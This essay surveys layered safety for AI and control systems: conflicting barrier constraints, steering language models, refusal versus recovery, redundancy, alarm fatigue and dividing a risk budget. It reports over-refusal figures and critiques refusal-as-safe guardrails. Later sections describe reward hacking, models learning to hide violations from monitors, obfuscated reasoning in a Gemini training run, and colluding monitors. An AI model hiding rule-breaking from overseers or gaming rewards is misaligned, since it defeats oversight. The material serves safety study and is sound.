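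An operator may also want to know how close a working system is to a conflict. Rousseas, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility Analysis and Constraint Selection in Optimization-Based Controllers*, reduced the compatibility test to a finite list of sums to check at each moment. They use these sums to calculate a distance to infeasibility, which is how far every limit could tighten before no action remained. In the corridor, this distance is half the width of the permitted range. With margins of 0.5 metres, each filter could tighten its speed limit by another 0.5 metres per second. A team that tracked this distance would see it shrink before the system failed.

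### What each remedy gives up

The most thorough remedy is to design the constraints together so that they are compatible. This preserves all of them, but it requires a model of the whole system, and changing one constraint means recalculating the rest.

Engineers often add a slack variable instead, which lets the program violate a constraint but penalises the violation. Reis and colleagues analyse controllers that apply slack to the requirement to approach the goal. If the barriers are compatible with one another, the machine stays safe but may not reach the goal. Slack on the safety constraints is riskier. *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) explains that it ensures the program has a solution, but not that the solution is safe.

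Slack can also spread violations over many constraints. Suppose two filters require the robot to move right at 1 metre per second or more, and a third requires it to move left at least that fast. Minimising the sum of the squared violations makes the robot move right at a third of a metre per second, which satisfies none of the filters. Dropping the third filter would let the robot satisfy the other two. Rousseas and colleagues criticise slack for mixing the question of which constraints to enforce with the question of how badly to violate them.

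Rousseas and colleagues divide the constraints into hard and soft ones. The hard ones, such as safety requirements and limits on the controls, always apply. The controller can drop some of the soft ones when constraints conflict. Finding the largest set of constraints that can be satisfied together is computationally hard, since even 20 soft constraints have about a million possible combinations. Rousseas and colleagues therefore developed faster approximate methods, which performed about as well as existing methods in simulations and needed less computation.

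Ranking works only if the hard constraints never conflict, which the method assumes. In the two-wall example, both constraints are about safety, so somebody would have to decide in advance which wall the robot may hit. A team that owns a safety layer is unlikely to volunteer to classify it as soft.

| Remedy | What it preserves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Design the constraints together | All of them, under the conditions in the model | The freedom to change one constraint separately |
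| Add slack to the goal | Safety, if the safety constraints are compatible | Reliable progress |
| Add slack to the safety constraints | Some answer at every moment | The guarantee of safety |
| Rank the constraints and drop soft ones | The hard constraints, if they are compatible | Whatever the dropped constraints protected |

### Barrier functions on language models

Several groups have applied these methods to language models by treating the growing text, or the model's activations, as the system being controlled. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, describes a filter that, at each word choice, removes candidates that would take the text past a toxicity threshold.

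*Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests a method for keeping a model a set distance from such a threshold. The test used a small, idealised model that processes two tokens. A classifier scores the last token for toxicity, and the controller can alter only the first. In 150 runs with an ordinary barrier, the median closest approach to the threshold was 0.08. With the new method, it was 0.34. No run crossed the threshold with either method, but 1.3% of runs with the new method entered the 0.1 margin it was supposed to protect. The researchers suspect that the simulation's discrete time steps caused these breaches, because the theory assumes continuous control.

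The wider margin required larger corrections, and the guarantee holds only if the controller can make corrections of any size. Where the first token has little influence on the last, the necessary correction grows without bound. A controller that can make only limited corrections may therefore have no permitted action, like the robot whose motor is too weak for the wind. Singh and colleagues make no claims about deployed models, which are far more complicated.

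In *BarrierSteer*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested barriers on complete language models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They trained safety probes and used each probe's score as a barrier. When a score shows that the activations are outside the safe set, the method corrects them before the model continues writing.

For a robot inside the safe set, a larger α allows later braking. It has the opposite effect here because this method acts only once the activations are outside the set, where a larger α requires a faster return. The table shows the results for the smallest model, Qwen2-1.5B. The attacks adapt to the defence, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

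| α | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 62% | 28% | 55.7% |
| 0.001 | 57% | 28% | 55.7% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 55.7% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50.2% |
| 1 | 3% | 77% | 37.8% |

Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 more than halved the attack success rate and barely changed how often harmless prompts were refused. The next increase doubled those refusals and reduced attack success by much less, although the refusal rate at that setting varied widely between runs. The trade-off also depends on the model. Gemma-2-9B refused between 32% and 35% of the harmless prompts at every setting, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded.

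The same team trained 14 barriers separately, for categories of harm such as fraud, violence and privacy violations, and then combined them. Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful answers to 22.8% of the test prompts without steering, 4.7% with an average single barrier and 0.86% with all 14. This supports stacking as a way to reduce harmful answers, but the comparison didn't count refusals of harmless prompts. Those could well be common, because the test used an α of 1, the setting at which the same model refused 77% of harmless prompts in the other experiment. That experiment used different barriers, so the figure may not carry over.

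The method of combining barriers adds some caution of its own. Tran and colleagues merge the scores *b*₁ to *b*ₖ into one:

merged score = −(1/κ) × ln(e^(−κ*b*₁) + … + e^(−κ*b*ₖ))

This is a smooth approximation to the lowest score and never exceeds it. If all *K* scores equal *b*, the merged score is *b* − ln(*K*)/κ, so merging adds a margin of up to ln(*K*)/κ, which grows with the number of barriers. With 14 barriers, the maximum margin is 0.026 when κ is 100 and 2.6 when κ is 1. In a test on Gemma-2-9B, lowering κ from 100 to 1 reduced the MMLU score from 71% to 44%. Tran and colleagues attribute the loss to excessive smoothing, and the extra margin probably contributed.

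In this setting, some correction nearly always satisfies every barrier. By the compatibility test, constraints can conflict only if their directions cancel. That happens easily on a line, where the only directions are left and right, but Qwen2-1.5B's activations have 1,536 dimensions, where 14 directions will almost never cancel exactly. Too many constraints are therefore more likely to cause worse answers and more refusals than to leave the program with no solution.

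### When refusal is the only option left

A chatbot can usually refuse a request, much as a machine without drift can stay where it is. A refusal contains no dangerous instructions, private data or abuse, so almost any content filter will pass it. The set of permitted replies is therefore rarely empty, but it may contain only refusals.

Suppose a bank's assistant has one layer that blocks replies containing account details and another that blocks replies about a payment unless they cite the transaction. A customer asks why a payment failed. The first layer blocks a precise answer, and the second blocks a vague one. Each layer permits one of the two answers, so testing the layers separately would suggest that the question has an acceptable answer, even though together they block both.

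The bank would see only an ordinary refusal. To find the cause, its engineers could write several candidate replies and run each one through every layer. If one layer blocks them all, it is probably too strict. If different layers block different candidates, the layers conflict, and changing one of them may be enough.

Even a refusal can break a rule if some layer requires an answer. For example, an operator might require the assistant to give a crisis helpline number whenever a user mentions suicide, while an output filter blocks any reply on the subject. Neither answering nor refusing would satisfy both rules.

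### Whether stopping is safe

Stopping an automated system is safe if something else keeps the situation under control. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) gives the example of a simulated F-16 whose automation assists the pilot. Two barriers keep the pilot's workload between a lower and an upper limit, and a third keeps the aircraft close to the path it would follow without assistance. By design, switching the assistance off always satisfies all three, so they can never conflict. The design relies on a well-trained pilot who can fly the aircraft alone.

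In *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025), Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue that guardrails for AI agents too often treat refusal as safe, even though refusing to steer a fast car near an obstacle can cause a crash. They define the safe set as the states from which some way of acting avoids failure from then on. Their safety filter therefore needs a monitor that recognises when the agent is about to leave this set and a fallback policy that takes over and steers it back.

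In a driving simulator test of the idea, a language model steered a vehicle past obstacles. The comparison included a version of Llama Guard, a safety classifier, trained to detect dangerous driving actions. Its only response was to stop. It had the lowest failure rate of any guardrail in the comparison, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the vehicle could crash. The vehicle reached its goal no more often than with no guardrail at all.

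Giving the stop-only monitor a fallback policy didn't help much either, because it flagged danger too late. It had learned to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, not whether a crash would become unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second that can brake at 6 metres per second squared needs about 19 metres to stop. A monitor that checks one second ahead raises the alarm 15 metres from the obstacle, when braking can no longer prevent the collision.

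Pandya and colleagues trained their own monitor and fallback policy together, so that the monitor would intervene while recovery was still possible. When this guardrail controlled the vehicle by itself, it reached the goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, reached the goal in 40% and failed in 59%. But the new monitor identified only 56% of the actions from which the fallback couldn't recover. The method also needs a simulator that reliably shows which actions lead to harm, and many tasks given to agents have no such simulator.

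Handing control to a person works only if the person responds. In another experiment, the guardrail could only advise a simulated driver. Its advice raised the share of successful drives from 45% to 64%. For a driver who responded only to advice that sounded urgent, the share rose from 26% to 42%.

Digital tasks can have deadlines too. In a shopping test, an agent had to get a cart below a $50 budget and could remove at most five items before checkout. If it stopped when it noticed the problem, the purchase would go over budget. The new guardrail succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The small model the guardrail was built on succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems, but a capable model may sometimes find a way to recover without a separate fallback policy.

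Many software tasks have no deadline but are still dangerous to leave half finished. Claude Code's auto mode ends the process after repeated denials when there is no user to ask. This is usually harmless if the agent is editing files under version control, but it may not be if the agent is changing a live system.

Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database in batches, copying each batch and then deleting the originals. One layer blocks deletions after the first 5,000. Another blocks the agent from writing customer data to the old database, because the company is about to retire it. Halfway through, the agent can neither finish the move nor restore the old database. If it stops, each database lacks half the customers.

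Both rules are reasonable, and neither blocked anything until record 5,000. By Pandya and colleagues' definition, however, the agent left the safe set with its first deletion. After that, no permitted sequence of actions could either complete the new database and remove the originals or restore the old database. A check of the whole plan would have caught this before the agent started. The agent could also have copied all 10,000 records before deleting any, so that it could stop safely at any point during the copying.

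## How caution in one layer can weaken another

In practice, a strict layer can weaken another by wearing out the person who reviews its alarms, or by teaching a model to hide evidence that the other layer depends on. The calculations so far have mostly assumed that one layer's error rates are unaffected by the other layers.

### Slices with holes

The psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model is the best-known picture of defence in depth. Each protection is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident happens only if the holes in all the slices line up. Dung and Mai (2025) observe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that AI developers once hoped for a single dependable way to make AI systems safe, but that Google DeepMind and OpenAI now both appeal to defence in depth.

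The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that safety devices make a system more complex and so create new ways for it to fail. James Reason's Swiss cheese model suggests that another slice can only help, because adding one doesn't open new holes in the others. But Reason warned in *Human Error: Models and Management* (2000) that real holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harmful content can also get through when an input filter and an output filter each see only half of an exchange.

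### Sagan's argument about guards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States rushed to put more guards at its nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) warned that this could backfire for three reasons: an added guard can cause the whole defence to fail, guards may rely on one another, and people may take more risks once they feel protected.

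Adding a component can introduce new dangers, as in an aircraft example that *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) takes from Sagan. A second engine keeps the plane flying if the other stops, but any engine can also catch fire and destroy the plane. If each engine has a 1% chance of stopping and a 0.01% chance of catching fire, the risk of losing the plane is about 1.01% with one engine, 0.03% with two or three, and 0.04% with four.

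This is worse than the common-cause failures described earlier, which can make an extra layer useless but not harmful. At a nuclear site, the equivalent of the fire is a guard who secretly works for the attackers. In an AI system, it could be a monitor that colludes with the agent it watches, or one with access to every user's conversations, which gives an intruder one more place to steal them from. Ghanem points out that attackers can also exploit whatever AI components share. In one experiment he cites, a few crafted files in the training data steered a code-writing model towards insecure suggestions. A reviewing model trained on the same files might learn to approve those suggestions.

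There is some direct evidence that safeguards can interfere with one another. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, six safeguards used together stopped fewer attacks than their separate results predicted, although nobody had compromised any of them.

Sagan's critics replied that adding guards can also protect against a traitor. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, notes that one traitor among five guards could be disastrous, but one among twenty would probably make little difference. A larger force also makes it possible to require at least two people for every critical job.

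### Relying on the other guards

Psychologists have long known that people are less likely to act when they think someone else will. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because its switches were upside down. More than 100 people had helped review the spacecraft. Norman suspects the number of reviewers was part of the reason nobody noticed.

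Sagan illustrated this effect, which he called social shirking, with a simple model. One guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If *e* is the effectiveness of each of *n* guards, the chance that at least one does the job is

1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ

Bunn objected that the result depends heavily on the assumed loss of effort. He tried multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each additional guard, instead of subtracting a fixed amount.

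| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, adding a third guard slightly reduces protection, and six guards provide none. Under the mildest assumption, every added guard helps. Bunn thought multiplication more plausible, since many sites use large guard forces and their managers evidently don't believe that effort falls to zero. He also noted that no public data showed which curve was right. Adding guards could even make each one more likely to stay and fight, because guards who expect to lose may run.

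Given the same input and threshold, a software filter produces the same score whether or not another filter follows it. But the engineers who tune it may accept more misses if they expect the next layer to catch them, and a human reviewer may trust a request that three filters have already passed. Similarly, Ghanem argues that reviewers who read a machine's verdict before forming their own view no longer judge independently of it, so they are more likely to repeat the machine's mistakes.

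An operator could measure this reliance with a ratio that Ghanem proposes for AI systems that check one another's work. It divides how often a checker misses another component's mistakes by how often it misses comparable mistakes from elsewhere. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of dangerous actions when they see no verdict, but 50% of similar actions when they see that a filter has approved them. The ratio is then 2.5.

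### Taking more risk

Sagan's remaining worry is overcompensation, in which people take more risks when safety measures are added. Norman gives the example of operators who push a machine past its first limit because they expect a second limit detector to catch any problem.

AI developers make a similar trade openly. Anthropic released Fable 5 when it did partly because wide safety margins made the release seem acceptable. This was deliberate and may have been a good choice, but it means Anthropic used some of the protection from those margins to offer a more capable model sooner rather than to lower the risk.

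Users may relax their own caution without noticing. Ghanem cites a controlled study in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. The study shows misplaced confidence in AI help, but because the assistant was a writing tool and not a safety layer, it does not show that people overcompensate for safeguards. No study cited here measures whether people give an agent riskier work because a classifier monitors it.

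Ghaffarzadegan simulated all three of Sagan's effects. In the simulation, infiltrators caused failures that made security fall as the guard force grew. Shirking wasted effort and made those failures worse. Overcompensation alone didn't reduce security, but it left the system in a state where an infiltrator could easily do damage. These results depend on assumptions about how fast infiltration grows and how people respond, so they show how the effects could combine but not how large they are.

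### Alarm fatigue

Caution in one layer most plainly weakens another when the second layer is a person who has to answer the first layer's alarms. Hospital monitors sound an alarm whenever a reading such as a patient's heart rate crosses a limit. A more cautious limit catches more emergencies but also produces more false alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew et al., 2014) reports on 31 days of alarms in five intensive care units. The monitors sounded about 187 alarms per bed per day, and 88.8% of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms the researchers checked were false.

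Alarm fatigue is the loss of attention that follows repeated alarms that need no action. *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2015) used video to time nurses' responses. The more of these alarms nurses had faced in the previous two hours, the more slowly they responded. Nurses who had faced more alarms may also have been busier, so distrust or fatigue may not explain all of the delay. But people do adjust to an alarm's record. In a laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most participants answered alarms about as often as they expected them to be true.

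For a filter with a human reviewer behind it, the arithmetic is simple. If the filter misses a share *m* of dangerous actions, and the reviewer stops a share *r* of the dangerous ones it flags, then

share of dangers stopped = (1 − *m*) × *r*

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and the filter behaves like the bell-curve example near the start. At the highest threshold in the table, the filter flags 90 of the dangerous actions and the reviewer stops 90% of those, or 81. The last column shows what percentage of the flagged dangerous actions the reviewer must still stop to reach 81 with a stricter filter.

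| Dangerous actions the filter misses | Actions sent to the reviewer | Share of these that are dangerous | Catch rate needed to stop 81 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 288 | 31% | 90% |
| 5% | about 540 | 18% | 85% |
| 1% | about 1,640 | 6% | 82% |

The strictest filter sends the reviewer nearly six times as many actions, but only nine more dangerous ones. If the extra reading lowers the reviewer's catch rate below 82%, the strictest filter makes the system less safe.

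The best evidence about agents is Anthropic's study of permission prompts, in which the testers' catch rate fell by about 70% over a long session. A fall of only 9% would cancel the benefit of the strictest filter in the table. The comparison is rough because the testers also had to approve routine commands, and a reviewer who saw only suspicious ones would probably stay more alert. The study also doesn't separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of time spent working. Still, it gives an operator good reason to treat a reviewer's attention as limited. Claude Code's auto mode does this by asking a person only after repeated denials.

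### Getting around a safeguard

Norman adds a fourth danger to Sagan's three, the dedicated worker problem. If a safety rule gets in the way of the work, the most dedicated workers will bypass it. They prop open locked doors with waste baskets and write down passwords that are too long to remember. Similarly, a user who keeps getting false refusals may switch to a model with fewer safeguards or approve every prompt without reading it.

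An AI agent can learn the same habit from training. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model attempt tasks and adjusts it to repeat whatever earns a high reward. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing its mission and a penalty when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Training favours a violation if

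reward with the violation − chance of detection × penalty > reward without it

Suppose a model earns 10 points for breaking a rule and 3 for obeying it, and loses 20 if a monitor detects the violation. If the monitor detects 30% of violations, breaking the rule earns an average of 10 − 6 = 4 points, so training favours it. Doubling the penalty to 40 lowers that average to −2, so training favours obedience. But a model that learns to cut its chance of detection to 5% would still earn an average of 8 points by breaking the rule. The harsher penalty therefore discourages open violations but doubles the advantage of hiding them, from 5 points to 10.

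Baum argues that such training can lead an agent to treat safety rules as obstacles rather than evidence of what its developers want. Separate training in good behaviour may not fix this, because a model that can tell the two kinds of training apart may learn to obey the rules in only one of them. This analysis of incentives doesn't establish how often real models follow them.

### A penalty that removed evidence

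Google observed a similar change in a real model. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor that reads this reasoning can detect cheating on programming tasks far better than one that sees only the model's actions and outputs. Even a monitor weaker than the model it watched was effective.

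In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which Google had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts. Taking a shortcut, or reward hacking, means scoring well without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the model used terms related to reward hacking 61% less often over the course of training. But solutions with the marks of a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

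Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the total then rose by the same 26%. At first, it would have mentioned 89 and left out 11. By the end, it would have mentioned 80 and left out 46, so a monitor that relied on the reasoning would have missed more than a third of the shortcuts. A developer who tracked only the model's vocabulary would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half.

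Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty could not depend on the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning caused the change. Both the penalty and the monitor were meant to reduce cheating, but the penalty removed evidence that the monitor needed. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

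Even if developers leave the reasoning alone, penalizing detected actions can teach a model to avoid detection. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor that works early in training may later fail to detect cheating. Their alternative lets the model learn from detected cheating but confines those changes to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In their experiments, this also prevented kinds of cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the task. They tested only small models with simple monitors.

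### Training techniques that share weaknesses

Dung and Mai look for shared weaknesses one step earlier, in the techniques that developers use or propose for making a model safe in the first place. They compare seven:

- **Learning from human feedback** rewards answers that people prefer.
- **Learning from AI feedback** uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization** trains a strong model under a weaker supervisor, in the hope that it will outperform its teacher.
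- **Debate** has two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Iterated amplification** has a person split hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the combined results.
- **Representation engineering** finds and changes patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

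They ask whether each technique has a real chance of failing under seven conditions. One is a high safety tax, meaning the technique adds so much expense or reduces performance so much that developers may refuse to use it. Another is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in many other areas.

| Condition | Techniques prone to fail | Unclear |
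|---|---|---|
| The safety tax is too high | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be safe early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI |
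| Emergent misalignment occurs | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Models generalise from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

Iterated amplification is marked "unclear" in two rows because Dung and Mai list it as not prone to deception or collusion in their summary table, but write in their discussion that it may be prone to both.

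The three techniques that are easiest to adopt (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation) share five of the seven weaknesses, so using all three adds less protection than three techniques with separate weaknesses would. Debate and representation engineering definitely share only one weakness, dangerous generalisation, and Dung and Mai recommend research on combining them. They worry that using representation engineering in training could make a model deceive more skilfully, much as a model trained with Google's penalty learned to mention fewer shortcuts.

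A shared condition, like the hard requests in the difficulty model, makes several techniques more likely to fail at once. Its effect depends on how likely the condition is and how often each technique fails when it occurs. Dung and Mai's table can't provide those probabilities. Its entries are judgements, which they call exploratory, and they deliberately chose general conditions that might affect many techniques. A list with more conditions specific to one technique would have shown less overlap. Even when two techniques are prone to failure under the same condition, they may fail in different cases.

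### When imperfect layers beat a better one

The usual reply to these objections is that several mediocre layers can still be much safer than one good layer. Dung and Mai compare a single technique that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, all of them fail at once only one time in ten billion. But if they always fail together, their combined failure rate is 10%, ten times the single technique's rate.

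In the beta-factor model from earlier, nearly all joint failures of ten layers come from the common cause, so the joint failure rate is about β × 10%. This is below the single layer's 1% only if β is below 10%, meaning that less than a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that defeats all ten. The requirement is looser if some cases are merely harder than others. In the earlier example with hard and easy requests, two layers jointly miss 4.9%, but ten would jointly miss about 0.24%, which is still below 1%.

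The layers must also work together, and a technique that is too expensive to adopt adds no protection. Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering all fit current ways of training models. Debate and iterated amplification are harder to add because they assume that a model acquires its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process. Scientist AI would need a new kind of system.

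Finally, a new layer must not damage the existing ones by more than it contributes. If it misses a share *c* of the dangers that reach it, adding it helps only if

the other layers' new joint miss rate < their old joint miss rate ÷ *c*

A layer that catches half of what the other layers all miss is worth adding unless it causes them to miss twice as much. If the new layer overlaps heavily with the others, a much smaller increase cancels its benefit. In Yang's test, Sonnet caught only 3 of the 29 dangerous actions that Haiku and Opus both missed. If adding a layer like that made the others jointly miss 12% more, perhaps because reviewers relaxed, the full stack would miss slightly more dangerous actions than before.

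An operator can check this by running the same dangerous cases with and without the new layer and recording what each of the other layers catches. Bunn recommended a similar approach for nuclear sites, using the mock attacks they already held. He wanted independent teams to design the exercises, because guards are unlikely to seriously consider that their own shirking could be a problem. He also noted that guards know when a mock attack is happening, so they may be more alert than usual. Dangerous commands planted in ordinary work, as in Anthropic's study, are a better test of how closely people pay attention when nothing seems wrong.

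## Sharing out a total risk budget

After deciding which layers to keep, an operator must set how strict each one is. It can do this by choosing a risk budget, the total probability of harm it accepts, and dividing it up. How the shares combine depends on whether they go to different hazards or to layers that guard against the same hazard.

Suppose an operator accepts a 0.1% chance that a task given to an agent ends in harm. The operator worries about leaked data and destroyed files, and gives each hazard half the budget, or 0.05%. The two shares must add up to 0.1% because either hazard alone does harm.

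Suppose the agent proposes a destructive command in 5% of tasks. The layers that guard against such commands can together miss 1% of them, because 5% × 1% is 0.05%. The miss rates of independent layers multiply, so two such layers could each miss 10%.

Confusing the two calculations leads to large errors. An operator who split the 1% evenly between the two layers, as if their miss rates added, would allow each to miss only 0.5%. The joint miss rate would be 0.0025%, 400 times stricter than intended. An operator who made the opposite mistake and multiplied across hazards might allow a 10% chance of each of two independent hazards, expecting a total of 1%, but would face a 19% chance of at least one.

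### Chance constraints and Boole's inequality

Control engineers divide budgets among hazards when they plan for a machine that faces random disturbances. The barrier filters in the corridor example allowed for the worst possible gust of wind, but if gusts follow a bell curve, there is no worst one. Engineers therefore limit the probability of breaking a rule, which they call a chance constraint:

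P(the machine breaks at least one limit) ≤ Δ

Here Δ is the risk budget. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) gives the example of a small self-flying aircraft. Its passengers accept a 1% chance of missing a goal, such as reaching a scenic area on time, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone.

The exact probability of breaking at least one of many limits is hard to calculate, because the same gust may affect several of them. Boole's inequality avoids the calculation:

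P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

The sum on the right counts twice the cases in which both A and B happen, so it can be too high but never too low. An engineer can therefore give each limit *i* a share δᵢ of the budget and check each limit separately against its share. If every limit passes and the shares add up to no more than Δ, the total risk stays within Δ, however the hazards are correlated.

### How much of the budget goes unused

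But that guarantee may leave some of the budget unused. Suppose an engineer divides a 1% budget equally among ten limits, so that each is allowed a 0.1% chance of failing.

| How the violations overlap | True chance of at least one violation | Unused share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Never happen together | 1% | None |
| Independent | 0.9955% | 0.45% |
| Always happen together | 0.1% | 90% |

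Ono and colleagues argue that most practical problems are much closer to the top of this table than to the bottom. For example, a vehicle that crashes into one obstacle won't usually crash into another. For an AI agent, leaking a file and overspending a budget probably also rarely happen together, although a single attacker who took over the agent could cause both.

In the worst case, the engineer could have given every limit the whole 1%. If errors follow a bell curve, a 0.1% risk requires a safety margin of 3.09 standard deviations, while a 1% risk requires 2.33. Dividing the budget by ten therefore makes each margin a third wider than it needs to be in this case.

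Lew, Bonalli and Pavone (2023), in *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation*, object that this waste can grow with the number of checks. Suppose a planner checks a car's distance from a wall once a second for ten seconds. If a 1% risk budget is split equally, each check gets 0.1%. If the planner checks a thousand times a second instead, each check gets 0.0001%, and the required margin grows from 3.09 to 4.75 standard deviations. The danger hasn't changed, because a car that is too close to the wall at one moment is almost certainly too close a millisecond later. With enough checks, the margin may become so large that the planner finds no permitted route. A safety layer that scores an answer after every token could have the same problem if its designers divided a budget equally among the tokens.

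Lew and colleagues instead simulate many complete journeys, which accounts for correlations over time, and record the worst violation in each. They then limit the average of these violations over the worst share of journeys, which also keeps the probability of any violation within the budget. In *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises*, Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard (2019) reduce the waste without simulation. They rewrite the random disturbances as independent components, then multiply probabilities where Boole's inequality would add them. Their bound was less conservative in the two control problems they tried.

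### Giving risk to the hazards that need it

An equal split also ignores how much each limit reduces performance. Ono and colleagues explain this with a racing car whose driver accepts a 0.1% chance of crashing. Driving close to the wall shortens the route at a corner but saves no time on a straight, so a good driver keeps a narrow margin at the corners and a wide one on the straights.

A computer can find such a division with iterative risk allocation, the method that Ono and Williams (2008) introduced in *Iterative Risk Allocation*. Ayton and Levine (2016), in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, a teaching note of the same name, describe the steps in plain terms:

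1. Divide the budget equally among the limits.
2. Turn each share into a fixed safety margin and find the best plan that respects all the margins.
3. Find the limits where the plan uses its full share of risk. These are active, and the rest are inactive.
4. Take back part of the unused risk from each inactive limit.
5. Divide the recovered risk equally among the active limits.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the plan no longer improves or when every limit is active.

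Suppose a driver has a risk budget of 0.4% for two corners and two straights, split evenly at 0.1% each. The fastest plan uses the full 0.1% at both corners but only 0.02% on each straight. If the method takes back half of the unused risk, each straight keeps 0.06%, which frees 0.08% in total. Each corner then gets 0.14%, and the total is still 0.4%.

The plan can't get worse from one round to the next, because taking back unused risk still allows the current plan and giving more to the active limits only adds options. But the method may stop before it finds the best division. If every limit is active, there is no unused risk to move, although moving some used risk might still help.

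Ono and Williams tested iterative risk allocation in simulations of 237 random problems with a 5% risk budget. Its plans required an average control effort of 0.091, compared with 0.350 for an older method that used one very conservative bound. The older method's plans failed less than 0.001% of the time, leaving nearly all of the budget unused, while plans from iterative risk allocation failed 3.8% of the time. A method based on random sampling found plans almost as good but took 212 seconds on average, while iterative risk allocation took a third of a second.

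The same idea works for hazards in an agent system. An operator could start with equal shares of the risk budget, see which limits block useful work, and move risk from limits the agent rarely approaches to those that block work.

### Moving the shares during a task

The best division of risk can change as a machine moves. Marques Barbosa and Löfberg (2026) point out in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* that fixed shares allow the same risk for a forbidden area whether it is near or far. Their controller recalculates the shares at every step, along with how strongly the vehicle corrects its errors.

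In their example, a vehicle had a total risk budget of 15% for leaving its permitted area or entering a forbidden one. The fastest version of the method took about 0.35 seconds per step, while trying every correction rule in turn took 224 seconds. A 0.35-second step is too slow for a controller that must act every tenth of a second, but it would be fast enough for many software agents.

The 15% covers only the next ten steps. The controller plans again at the following step with a fresh 15%, so the chance of a violation over a long journey can be higher. An operator who renews an agent's risk budget each session has the same problem. With a budget of 1% per session, the chance of at least one harm in 100 independent sessions can reach 63%.

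A budget only caps risk, so two plans with the same budget can differ greatly in actual risk. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) compares ways of spreading one budget over the steps of a simple plan. Allowing more risk in the later steps produced the strongest permitted action, averaging 0.349, with a 1.74% chance of breaking the safety limit. Shifting risk to the earlier steps reduced the action to 0.237 and the chance to 0.25%.

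When several agents share a risk budget, one may have more than it needs while another can't find a permitted route. *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (2025) offers two solutions. One moves unused risk to the agents that are stuck. The other treats risk as a traded good and adjusts its price until the agents' total demand fits the budget.

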